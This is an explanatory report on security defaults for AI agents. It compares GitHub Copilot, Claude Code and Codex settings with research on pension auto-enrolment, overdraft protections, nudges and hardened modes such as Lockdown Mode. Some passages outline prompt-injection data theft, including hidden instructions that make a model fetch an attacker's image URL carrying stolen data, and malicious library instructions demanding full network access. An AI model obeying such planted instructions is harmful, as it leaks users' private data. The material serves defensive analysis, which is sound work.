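On September 24, GitHub announced a similar policy for Copilot features. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) explains that enterprise administrators could enable new features, disable them or let each organisation decide. If they did nothing, unconfigured features that were generally available would turn on from October 22. Previews would stay off, and existing choices would stay in place. The rollout was gradual, and Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot’s defaults need a deliberate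 decision* (2026) found that GitHub's documentation still described the policy as inactive on the day it was due to start.

The feature policy matters more for security than the model policy because it covers servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and data. Enabling the policy lets developers make connections that an administrator may never have considered, although it doesn't make any connections itself. One server might give the agent access to private documents, and another might let strangers' messages reach it. Together they could complete Willison's lethal trifecta, even if each looked harmless alone.

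The consultancy Convective objected in *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* that "a default that flips on by itself is a change nobody reviewed". It advised organisations without a review process to choose "Disabled" and said it would never leave the MCP setting to a default. Convective sells help with such settings and so benefits if administrators worry about them, but its objection doesn't depend on that. The software company Hyrax similarly warned in *GitHub Copilot's August 26 Deadline* (2026) that teams would "accept defaults by omission" if they missed the deadline for models.

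The disagreement is about how to interpret an untouched setting. Some administrators had never looked at it. Others may have seen that a model was off and left the setting alone because they wanted it off. GitHub preserved explicit choices, but it could not tell these two groups apart, and its new policy treated both as if they had no objection. A banner helped administrators who opened the settings page by showing how many feature policies they had not configured.

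Leaving everything off would also have caused problems, because developers would have had to wait for an administrator to approve each new model, even if nobody had a reason to refuse it. The wait matters more when older models are retired. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* reported in November that GitHub was retiring ten models by December 18. The replacements would turn on automatically for most customers, but administrators who had declined the default had to act.

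### What developers gain from looser defaults

GitHub and Anthropic both justify their changes by citing benefits to users. GitHub says people get the latest models without waiting for an administrator. Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for hours without interruption, and that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Auto mode may not explain all of that difference, because teams that chose it may already have been more enthusiastic about agents. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

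The companies benefit too. An agent that runs for hours gets more use than one that waits for approval, and a model that appears automatically gets tried more often than one an administrator has to enable. If something goes wrong, however, much of the loss falls on the user or on people like the hospital's patients. The developer may get bad publicity or lose customers, but it usually doesn't bear the full loss from a stolen file. A company could therefore choose a looser default than its users would want if they understood the risk.

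That doesn't show that either company did so. Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than the approvals it replaced, and if so, the change serves both its commercial interest and its users' safety. Some defaults also seem to go against the developer's immediate interest. Codex would probably get more use with the network on, but OpenAI leaves it off by default. GitHub could have offered Claude Fable 5.2 to every business customer on the model's first day in Copilot, but it didn't.

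The price of a protection also affects users' incentive to keep it on. An automatic reviewer is another model, so running it costs money. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, and OpenAI warns that automatic review can add to a customer's usage. Anthropic also charged for its reviewer at first, but stopped on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans a week before it made auto mode the default. If it had kept the charge, users on a tight budget would have had a reason to turn the reviewer off, and some might have chosen the mode with no checks.

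Bargaining power may partly explain why companies treat individual and business customers differently. GitHub gave individual users new models in February with no notice period, while businesses got theirs six months later and had 28 days to refuse. Anthropic also changed the default for individuals first. A large customer can complain to a sales representative or take its contract elsewhere, and its administrator is formally responsible for the settings. The journalist has no such leverage, even if an attack on her would do more harm.

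GitHub is considering an arrangement that would rely less on administrators' inaction. *Global model policy generally available* says GitHub may require administrators to make an explicit decision about the model policy and stop letting individual models inherit a default. This active choice would let an administrator who wants new models off say so before anything changes, though a busy one could still pick whichever answer dismisses the question.

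## Do people keep the setting they are given?

When GitHub changed its rule for unconfigured features, it could not tell which administrators wanted a feature off and which had never looked at the setting. Employers have the same difficulty with workplace pensions, because an employee who hasn't joined may have decided against saving or may never have thought about it. One way to find out is to change what happens to people who do nothing and see how many object.

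### Automatic enrolment in a pension plan

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large US health care and insurance company that changed the default for its 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up to take part, decide how much to pay in and choose among nine funds. From then on, the company enrolled all new hires automatically and paid 3% of their salary into a money market fund, a low-risk investment that usually earns little. Employees could decline, or change the rate or the fund, at any time.

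Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it. They looked at both groups at the point when their members had worked there for between 3 and 15 months:

| | Hired in the year before | Hired in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| What happened if they did nothing | They stayed out of the plan | They joined at 3%, in the money market fund |
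| Share of employees taking part | 37% | 86% |
| Share of participants paying exactly 3% | 11% | 76% |
| Average contribution among participants | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |
| Share of employees with both the 3% rate and the default fund | About 1% | 61% |

The company had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, which could have explained some of the rise. But Madrian and Shea compared two earlier groups, only one of which had faced the full waiting period, and found nearly the same participation (48.7% and 49.4%).

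The default suited many of these employees badly. Once employees had worked there for a year, the company added 50 cents for every dollar they contributed, up to 6% of pay. Someone who earned $40,000 and stayed at 3% would receive $600 a year from the company and miss out on another $600. The new hires also put 80% of their contributions into the money market fund, while earlier employees had put about 70% of theirs into shares.

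Some of the people who stayed at 3% would probably have saved more without the default. If automatic enrolment had affected only people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of the new hires would have been paying 3%, but 65% were. The difference, about one new hire in eight, is people who would have joined anyway and probably chosen another rate. Even so, average contributions across all employees, including those who paid nothing, rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%.

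A moderately strict default could have a similar effect on an agent's users. It would protect people who never open the settings page, but the journalist might keep it when she would otherwise have chosen a stricter setting.

People moved away from the default over time. In their first month, 92% of the automatically enrolled participants had both the default rate and the default fund, compared with 57% after 15 months. But hardly anyone left the plan. Those who declined did so in the first month, and participation then stayed at about 85%.

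### Why people keep a default

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default: changing it takes effort, people take it as a recommendation, and they judge other options against it. These reasons lead to different predictions about security settings.

Changing a setting takes effort, and so does deciding what to change it to. Madrian and Shea think the effort of deciding matters more for pensions. Employees had to choose a contribution rate between 1% and 15% and divide the money among nine funds, and people tend to postpone complicated decisions. Employees moved away from the default slowly, which fits this explanation because they had time to learn about their options.

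If effort is the main reason, users will keep a protection as long as turning it off takes more work than keeping it. The hobby programmer might keep a network block for years if she has to edit a configuration file to lift it, but she might drop it within a day if it interrupts her every hour and she can stop the interruptions with one keypress.

Implied endorsement means that people treat the default as advice from whoever set it. Madrian and Shea found evidence for this among employees hired before their company began automatically enrolling new hires in its retirement plan, with a money market fund as the default. These earlier employees had to enroll themselves and choose a fund. Those who enrolled after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had enrolled before it. Saving effort can't explain this, because both groups had to make a choice.

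A default may therefore influence people it doesn't apply to. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual users of Claude Code, its enterprise customers kept manual approval for a while, but some of them may have read the change as a recommendation. Reading a default as an endorsement can also mislead people, because a developer may choose a setting for a typical user and the journalist may take it as advice about her own situation.

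The third explanation is that people judge changes against what they already have and feel losses more strongly than gains. Economists call this the endowment effect. An employee already in the plan may see leaving as the loss of a pension, while one outside it may see joining as a pay cut. Similarly, a user may see a network block as the loss of a feature if the agent has always had access, but see lifting the block as a loss of protection if it was there from the start. If so, developers will meet more resistance if they tighten a default after launch than if they launch with the stricter setting.

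A default may also change what people want. In an experiment on employee savings, Blumenstock and co-authors found that the default changed employees' attitudes to saving and made them more likely to choose to save after the study ended.

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which of the three explanations (effort, endorsement or endowment) matters most. Two trained raters read the designs of published default studies and scored how much each explanation was likely to apply. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored high on endorsement or endowment, but a high score on effort made no detectable difference.

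Effort may still matter, because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to leave the default. Outside the laboratory, that difficulty can vary enormously. In Chile, people who didn't want to be organ donors could once tick a box when renewing their identity card, but later needed a notarised statement. The scores were also the raters' guesses, since few studies had measured what participants were thinking. Jachimowicz and colleagues did cite one experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them, as the endorsement explanation predicts.

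### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues also combined these studies in a meta-analysis of 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, with 73,675 participants in total. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default increased the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average.

To include other outcomes, such as amounts of money, they used a standardised measure called Cohen's d:

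d = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) / standard deviation

The meta-analysis found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large for this kind of research. But results varied a great deal across comparisons. The effect was positive in 46, unclear in ten and negative in two. It tended to be larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. The meta-analysis didn't examine security settings as a separate category, so developers can't use it to predict how large the effect of a particular security default would be.

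Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that forbids no option and barely changes financial incentives. Other nudges include reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbours. People have argued fiercely about whether nudges work, and the dispute is sometimes cited as evidence against defaults.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled about 450 effects from more than 200 publications. The average effect was positive, but small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones. That is a sign of publication bias, in which researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study if it finds an effect. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, so if only the successes are published, the published average is too high.

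Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that tries to correct for the missing studies. The overall average fell almost to zero:

| Source and type of intervention | Average d as published | Average d after adjusting for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults only | 0.68 | 0.80 |
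| Mertens and colleagues, all nudges | 0.43 (corrected from 0.45) | 0.31 if the bias is moderate, 0.03 if severe |
| Maier and colleagues, all nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, nudges that give information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Maier and colleagues, nudges that help people carry out their intentions | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Maier and colleagues, nudges that change how options are structured | 0.58 | 0.12 |

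Defaults belong to the last category, along with other interventions such as changing the range of options. Mertens and colleagues estimated the effect of defaults alone at 0.62, close to the figure from Jachimowicz and colleagues, but did not adjust it for bias. Maier and colleagues found the evidence on the whole category inconclusive, with an adjusted estimate of 0.12 and a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They did not estimate the effect of defaults separately, so their title claims more about defaults than they showed.

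Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also doubted the original average but named defaults as an exception. They cited the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so the exception is only as reliable as that analysis.

Publication bias seems to be a smaller problem for defaults than for nudges as a whole. Both teams used trim and fill, which estimates which results are missing from a lopsided set of studies and adds them back. This reduced the average effect to 0.08 for nudges in general but raised it from 0.68 to 0.80 for defaults, which suggests that the missing studies of defaults had found larger effects than the published ones. Such corrections are unreliable when effects vary as much as these do, so 0.80 is probably not a better estimate than 0.68.

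The near-zero average for nudges is open to question. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction models assume the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the observed effects were positive. Either researchers hid many failures, or most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, and the data can't show which is true.

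Replication Index also argues that an average over such different interventions means little. The largest effect in the collection came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions and customers ate more. That number doesn't help a developer choose a default for network access.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) gives another reason to distrust published results on nudges. It compared nudges in academic journals with all the suitable trials run by two US teams that test nudges for government agencies. The nudges in journals raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by 8.7 percentage points on average, and those in the government trials raised it by 1.4 points. Publication bias could account for the whole difference, because the typical group in an academic trial had only 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in a government trial.

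DellaVigna and Linos excluded trials that changed a default, to keep the rest comparable, and noted that government teams could rarely change defaults anyway. Their figures are therefore not evidence that defaults lose most of their effect outside universities. The figures also show how much small studies can overstate effects, and some studies of defaults were small. The pension results don't have this weakness because they come from the payroll records of whole companies.

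### How much of the effect lasts

Another problem with the pension results is that early participation is a weak guide to how much people save in the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed employees at nine US firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

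Calculated in the way earlier research suggested, these policies raised savings by 2.6% of income. When Choi and colleagues took account of what happened later, the figure fell to 0.6%, for four reasons:

- Employees who had to sign up themselves joined later or raised their contributions, which closed much of the gap.
- Many employees declined the automatic increases.
- Many left the firm before they had earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions.
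- Employees who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

The effect on what people did at first was real, but much of it didn't turn into retirement savings. A model that Choi and colleagues cite may explain why many employees leave their contributions unchanged for a while and then change them. In the model, the trouble of changing a contribution is equivalent to losing about $250. That is enough to delay a change with little immediate benefit, but not to stop someone who would gain a lot.

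Security settings could lose some of their effect in similar ways. An employee who changes jobs usually starts again at the new firm's lowest default rate. A user who switches agents also starts with the new product's defaults, and may lose protections they had set up in the old one. Even a short lapse can matter. An employee can withdraw years of savings on leaving a job, and a user who has kept a network block on for months can have a password stolen if they lift it for an afternoon.

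The catch-up seen in pension plans is less likely among users of AI agents. Employees outside a plan gain more reason to join over time, as their pay rises and the employer's contribution becomes more secure, but a user without a protection may have no such reason to turn it on until after an attack.

The automatic increases are also informative because each one noticeably reduces employees' take-home pay. In 21 pension plans, employers raised employees' contributions at regular intervals unless the employee declined. On average, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. In a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance was about 60%.

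An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%, but its data mostly ended before the first increase took effect, so it left out people who declined when their pay was about to fall. A developer could make the same mistake by counting how many users have a protection enabled when they install the agent, instead of how many still use it after it has blocked something they wanted.

People will sometimes keep a default that becomes more expensive if opting out also becomes more expensive. In the UK, the minimum default pension contribution rose from 2% of income to 8% without a significant increase in opt-outs. But over the same period, the employer contribution that employees gave up by opting out rose from 1% to 3% of income. Users who keep a network block get no such reward, only a lower chance of an attack, which they can't see.

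### Who stays put

Some people keep a default because they would have chosen it anyway, and others because they are slow to change it. Madrian and Shea found that 74% of new hires earning less than $20,000 had both the default 3% contribution rate and the default fund, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. Lower-paid employees may be more easily influenced by defaults, or 3% may be closer to what they can afford.

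In *Who Is Easier to Nudge?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) used a statistical model to separate these explanations in the pension plans of ten large companies. They found that young employees and employees with low incomes were slower to leave the default, even after accounting for the contribution rates people preferred.

A plan with an unusually high default makes the pattern clearer. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes an employer that enrolled people at 12% of pay and added money only to contributions above that level. Contributing exactly 12% was therefore probably a poor choice for most employees, since it tied up a lot of their income and brought in no money from the employer. After a year, 25% were still at the default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed earned about a third less than one would expect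 from their colleagues' contribution rates and salaries.

Most people may therefore switch away from an extreme default, but some of those it suits least may keep it. One possible reason is that people with low incomes find it harder to make an active decision, perhaps because they have less time or financial knowledge.

These studies are about money, and income may not have the same effect on how people configure an agent. But the findings suggest that users who stay with a default are not a random sample. Warford and colleagues found that at-risk users often lack time and knowledge about digital safety, so they may be among those who keep a default even when it fits them badly. A developer who expects at-risk users to correct a loose setting may be relying on the people least likely to do it.

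People can change one setting without reviewing the others. Among the new hires in Madrian and Shea's study who had changed their contribution rate or their fund, 30% still had all their money in the money market fund, compared with about 6% of earlier employees. The hobby programmer might spend an evening adjusting which sites her agent can reach and never notice that it keeps no log.

### When a firm wants customers to leave

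Pension defaults last partly because nobody is trying hard to move employees out of them. US banks, by contrast, have a reason to move customers out of the overdraft default, because they earn fees when they let customers spend more than they have in their accounts. Under federal rules from 2010, a bank can't charge these fees on cash-machine withdrawals or everyday debit-card purchases unless the customer has agreed to the service. Like Codex's network block, this protection applies unless the customer opts out.

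Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, argues that such defaults can be "slippery" instead of sticky. In a 2013 post on the blog Credit Slips, Willis explains that banks made it more burdensome for customers to keep the protective default than to leave it. For example, if a bank offers overdraft cover at every login, a customer has to refuse each time to stay protected but only has to accept once to stop the offers. This effort pushes customers to leave the default, whereas the effort of opting out kept employees in the pension plan.

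Willis adds that the people who leave the default may be those who would have benefited most from keeping it. A bank earns most from customers who often run out of money, so it can aim its offers at them rather than at customers who never overdraw and would pay no fees. The default can then appear to protect customers while doing little for those who need it.

Willis concludes that a protective default is unlikely to work when firms have the motive and the means to move people out of it, unless the law also regulates the product. For an agent, the equivalent would be a floor of protections that users can't give up, however often someone asks them to.

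People may leave a default even when no firm pushes them to. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that people may also leave because they don't know what the default does for them. They call this uninformed opt-out, though a lack of information is more often assumed to make people stay put. A user who sees "network access: off" might take it for a fault and turn access on, without knowing that the block prevents a hijacked agent from sending files to a stranger.

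### Which agent settings resemble pensions, and which overdrafts?

Some agent settings, like a pension, run in the background. Codex's log export, for example, interrupts no one while it is off, and the administrator has to know it exists and choose where to send the records before turning it on. The hospital administrator could easily leave it off for years. A provider's data retention rules are similar, because users see no difference from day to day.

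A network block is more like the protection against overdraft fees. When it stops the hobby programmer's agent from downloading a library, she is in much the same position as a customer whose card has just been declined. She wants something immediately, the protection is in her way, and the product may offer to remove it on the spot. The same is true of a mode that requires her to approve every command.

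| | Pension enrolment | Block on overdraft fees | Log export in an agent | Network block in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When people notice the default | On payday, as a small deduction | When a payment fails or the bank makes an offer | Almost never | Whenever a task needs a blocked site |
| What they must do to leave | Decide on a rate and a fund, or decline | Say yes once | Find the setting and arrange storage | Often approve one request or change one setting |
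| What they gain at once by leaving | Slightly higher pay | The payment goes through | Nothing visible | The task continues |
| Likely result | Most people stay, at least at first | Many of those who need it leave | Most people stay | Users who need the network often leave |

None of these studies measured the two agent settings, so the last row is a prediction. If it is right, loose defaults will usually last longer than strict ones, because users mostly notice the strict ones. The rise in auto-approval among experienced users of Claude Code is consistent with this, although some of them may have wanted that setting from the start.

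The comparison with overdrafts is imperfect because a bank earns money directly from a customer's mistake, whereas an agent's developer gains from heavier use but not from the theft of a file. The programmer may also be right to lift the block, because she needs the library, but she may lift it for every site when she needs only one. A developer can make this less likely by putting the option to allow one site next to the refusal and the option to allow everything somewhere less convenient. The easiest way to continue the task then also keeps most of the protection.

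An attacker may also want an agent's user to change the default settings, whereas nobody gains much by persuading a stranger to leave a pension plan. For example, someone who publishes a malicious library could write in its installation instructions that the agent needs full network access. A user who has often followed such instructions may not notice anything odd.

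## Do the people most at risk turn extra protection on?

A strict default does little good if the users it hinders soon switch it off. Many developers, including OpenAI, Apple and Google, therefore give everyone a convenient default and add a hardened mode for the few who face serious attackers.

The arrangement has advantages. The hobby programmer doesn't give up features to stop hired hackers who have no interest in her. The journalist can get much stronger protection than a developer could impose on everyone, since few people would accept an assistant that can't open a live web page. The developer doesn't have to work out who is at risk, because users decide for themselves and often know more about their enemies than a software company does. But this depends on exposed people finding the mode, realising it is meant for them and leaving it on.

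### OpenAI's two modes

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. At first it was available only on plans for large companies, education and healthcare, and an account administrator had to turn it on. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. The hospital administrator could have used it from the start if his hospital had an eligible plan, but the journalist would have had to wait almost four months if she paid for her own account.

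The mode is meant to stop the last step of a data theft. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, explains that a malicious instruction can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file, and can still distort an answer. What the mode limits is the model's ability to send data out. It removes or restricts tools instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack:

| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode |
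|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT sees only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT fetches none from the web and may not show any in ordinary answers |
| Deep research, which runs long searches | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | The user can't give it network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis, but users can still upload their own |
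| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | The administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow |

Images are on the list because an attacker can use them to steal text. A hidden instruction can make the model request an image from the attacker's server, with the stolen data included in the image's address. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode, which removes one part of the "lethal trifecta", the means of sending data out.

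OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode stops every data theft, since data could still leave through an enabled app or an unforeseen technique. The mode also has no effect on network access in Codex, so a programmer who turns it on in ChatGPT has not changed what her coding agent can reach. With the mode on, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

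OpenAI's other hardened mode protects against account break-ins. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced it on April 30 for people such as journalists, elected officials and dissidents. Users must sign in with a physical security key or a passkey (a login credential stored on a device) instead of a password. Sessions are shorter, and users get an alert at each login. OpenAI also stops using their conversations to train models.

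The biggest sacrifice is easy account recovery. OpenAI disables recovery by email and text message, because an attacker may already control the user's mailbox or phone number. Users have to keep a backup passkey, security key or recovery key, and OpenAI's support staff can't help them recover the account. A woman who leaves an abusive partner in a hurry, without any of these keys, could lose her account for good.

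The two modes leave different things unprotected. Advanced Account Security covers Codex logins and model training, which Lockdown Mode doesn't, but it does nothing to stop a hijacked agent from sending data out. The journalist would probably need both and would have to find out that they are separate.

### The phone makers' versions

Apple introduced Lockdown Mode for iPhones in 2022, and Google followed in 2025 with Advanced Protection Mode for Android. Google already had a similar programme for its accounts, with stricter checks on logins and downloads.

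| Mode | Main threat | What the user gives up | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Lockdown Mode | Spyware that exploits flaws in the phone | Most types of message attachment, FaceTime calls from new contacts, parts of some websites | Individual websites and 2G networks, but few other features |
| Android's Advanced Protection Mode | Spyware and malicious apps | Apps from unknown sources, outdated mobile networks | Few, since the mode makes key protections harder to turn off |
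| OpenAI's Lockdown Mode | Data theft through prompt injection | Live web access, agent mode, deep research | Single chats, and apps that an administrator allows |
| OpenAI's Advanced Account Security | Account takeover | Passwords, recovery by email or text, help from support staff | None for recovery |

Apple's Lockdown Mode has the longest record. According to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026), Apple knows of no successful attack on a device in this mode by mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments. The head of Amnesty International's security lab hadn't seen evidence of such an attack either.

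This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite support the article's title. Spyware makers try to avoid detection, so some attacks may have succeeded without anyone noticing. There could also be few known cases because few people use the mode. But its users presumably include many likely targets, and researchers have seen it block at least one version of the Pegasus spyware.

In early 2026, the FBI seized the iPhone of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and couldn't get into it. Freedom of the Press Foundation credits Lockdown Mode, but *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues, 2024) says that nobody can conclusively attribute the FBI's failure to the mode.

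OpenAI's modes have no comparable record, since they are less than a year old and OpenAI has not said how many attacks they have stopped.

### How many people use them?

OpenAI doesn't publish how many people use either of its modes, and Apple doesn't publish how many use Lockdown Mode. Mader and colleagues suspected that few people use Apple's mode, partly because they had seen so little public discussion of it. If they are right, lack of availability can't be the main reason, since over 94% of iOS devices have a version that includes the mode.

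The best substitute is data on two-factor authentication, an older and much less demanding protection. The figures below come from X's *Account Security*, a literature review by Golla, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, SC Media's *Facebook to mandate high security program for politicians, journalists* and Microsoft:

| Service | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropbox, 2016 | Optional | Under 1% of users had it on |
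| Google, 2018 | Optional | Under 10% of users had it on |
| X (then Twitter), late 2021 | Optional | 2.6% of active users had it on |
| Microsoft's free business accounts | On unless the customer declines | 94% of 20 million customers kept the security settings that include it |
| Facebook, high-risk accounts, 2021 | Required in a limited test | Over 90% enrolled |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Microsoft's customers are organisations, and Facebook combined its requirement with simpler enrolment and more customer support. The figures for optional protection are also several years old. But these differences are far too small to explain the whole gap.

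Many of the people most at risk don't sign up for extra protection, so low uptake matters more than it would if only ordinary users went without it. In 2021, Meta expanded Facebook Protect, a programme for accounts that attackers are likely to target, such as those of journalists and human rights defenders. According to Meta's *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries* (2021), more than 1.5 million accounts had enabled it since September. Nearly 950,000 of them, more than six in ten, had not used two-factor authentication until Meta approached them.

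*Why wouldn't someone think of democracy as a target?* (Consolvo et al., 2021) is based on interviews with 28 people involved in US political campaigns. Most participants described two-factor authentication as underused, especially on personal accounts, and text-message codes were by far the most common form. Security keys resist phishing much better, but every participant who used one had some background in computer security. The sample is small and skewed towards experienced professionals, who probably know more about the threat than the average volunteer.

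### What automatic enrolment achieved

Google and Microsoft responded to low uptake by changing the default. Google began turning on two-step verification, its name for two-factor authentication, for users who hadn't chosen it. Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that the company had enrolled over 150 million people and seen a 50% drop in compromised accounts among them. Google also required two-step verification for over 2 million YouTube creators.

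Microsoft introduced its security defaults, which include two-factor authentication, for new customers in October 2019. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that by May 2022 the defaults covered more than 30 million organisations, which suffered 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers as a whole. Microsoft then extended the defaults to older customers who had never changed a security setting. An administrator could postpone the change for up to 14 days or decline it. Like GitHub, Microsoft took an untouched setting to mean no objection, but it did so to add a protection instead of a feature.

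Both companies' results probably overstate how much the protection helps. Google did not explain how it calculated its 50% figure, even when TechTarget asked. Microsoft compared organisations that differ in other ways, and newer customers may have fewer old systems for attackers to exploit. But it is plausible that the protection reduces hacking, since Weinert says that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked it.

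Automatic enrolment also has drawbacks. Some Google users complained and asked how to turn it off. Golla and colleagues cite a survey of 4,275 people at Brigham Young University, taken a year after the university made two-factor authentication compulsory. Half said they had been locked out at least once. Another study they cite put the average time users spend on two-factor authentication at tens of minutes a year.

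These programmes protect people who don't know they are at risk, which an optional mode can't do. They don't replace hardened modes, though. A developer can ask everyone to tap a prompt on their phone, but 94% of customers would be unlikely to keep a default that removed live browsing, and someone facing a government's hackers may need more protection than a tap provides.

### Why exposed people leave the mode off

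Some people don't believe anyone would attack them. In the interviews by Consolvo and colleagues, one participant said that thinking of your own messages as a target "steps into the realm of paranoia, conspiracy theories, and self-aggrandizing". The participant added that people in politics often have big egos but still don't assume they are targets. In a 2020 study of 50 Black Lives Matter activists, cited by Mader and colleagues, only five were concerned about hacking or flaws in their devices.

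Developers' descriptions can reinforce this. Apple calls Lockdown Mode an "extreme protection" for "very few individuals" and adds that most people never face such attacks. A journalist asked Freedom of the Press Foundation whether a feature for so few people was worth recommending. The foundation's trainer had read the same sentence as a sign that Apple had journalists in mind.

OpenAI has also sent mixed messages. Its February announcement called prompt injection an especially important risk, but in June its FAQ said the attack "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. The help page now calls it a known security risk. The programmer and the journalist read the same page, so it is hard to reassure the programmer without also reassuring the journalist.

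Some people at risk never come across their phone's hardened mode. To turn it on, an iPhone user has to scroll to the bottom of a settings menu, read a long explanation, confirm twice, enter a passcode and restart the phone. Even people who have turned on a hardened mode can miss part of it. In 2026, Google added intrusion logging to Advanced Protection. It stores an encrypted record of security events where spyware on the phone can't alter it. Reporters Without Borders' *New Protection Feature Against Sophisticated Spyware* warns that people who had already turned on device protection will probably find the log switched off.

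A warning can also come too late. Since 2021, Apple has warned users in over 150 countries that mercenary spyware had targeted them, and the warnings recommend Lockdown Mode. This advice is useful against the next attack, but Apple sends it only after detecting one, so a user who waits for it faces the first attack with ordinary settings. Someone whose agent has forwarded a file without their knowledge may not get a warning at all.

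Extra protection also puts people off because it removes features, which can be the ones that exposed people need. Apple's mode blocks common document types, including PDFs, in its Messages app. The user can't make an exception for one file or sender, so opening a blocked file means turning off the whole mode. FaceTime rejects calls from people the user has never called. Freedom of the Press Foundation's trainer, who uses the mode every day, found that it sometimes blocked texts from unfamiliar numbers, including a few from people the trainer wanted to talk to. A reporter could miss a story that way. The journalist with 40,000 leaked pages would have a similar problem in ChatGPT, which could still read the files she uploads but couldn't run deep research on the companies named in them.

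Extra protection may be less disruptive than people fear. Mader, a computer scientist at no unusual risk, used an iPhone in Lockdown Mode for three months and noticed few big changes most of the time. The worst annoyances were repetitive notifications and occasional failures, such as a hiking map that vanished from a website. Mader also blamed the mode for problems it hadn't caused, including a failed ticket purchase. Vague descriptions of a mode make this mistake more likely, since users who don't know what it blocks may blame it for everything that breaks.

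Finally, using a mode that few others use can make a person conspicuous. The software company Cryptee has shown that a website can detect Apple's mode from how the browser behaves. If the mode is rare, this singles out the visitor as someone with something to protect. Websites can't detect ChatGPT's mode this way because it sends them no live requests, but the web version shows a "Lockdown Mode" label next to the text box, which a controlling partner or a border guard will see if they look at the screen.

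### Exposed through someone else

Attackers may also target a person because of someone they know. Several people close to the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, including his fiancée, were targets of Pegasus shortly before and after his murder in 2018. Apple's phrase "because of who they are or what they do" fits Khashoggi much better than his fiancée.

In interviews by Consolvo and colleagues, one participant described a sensitive political campaign email that goes to five or six people, some on campaign accounts, some on personal ones and one on a private domain that nobody maintains. An attacker needs to get into only one of these accounts to read the email.

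Suppose, with invented numbers, that six people share such a thread and each has a 10% chance of losing control of their account. If the break-ins are independent of each other, the chance that the thread leaks is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

If the journalist is one of the six and makes her own account impossible to break into, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To lower it much further, she would have to persuade the other five to protect their accounts too, although they have less reason to think anyone is after them. Similarly, a photographer on her team might connect an agent to their shared folder and see no reason to turn on a hardened mode, since the photographs will be public in a week.

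### Prompts, administrators and temporary use

Promoting optional modes better may not persuade many more people to turn them on. Golla and colleagues tested different messages on Facebook, in experiments with about 620,000 users on average, none of whom had two-factor authentication. A headline that presented security as something users could improve themselves raised the number who clicked to turn it on by 33%. An explanation of how the protection works raised it by 28%, and a full-screen prompt raised it by over 20%. But only about 1% had clicked on the plainest message, so even a 33% increase left the share very small.

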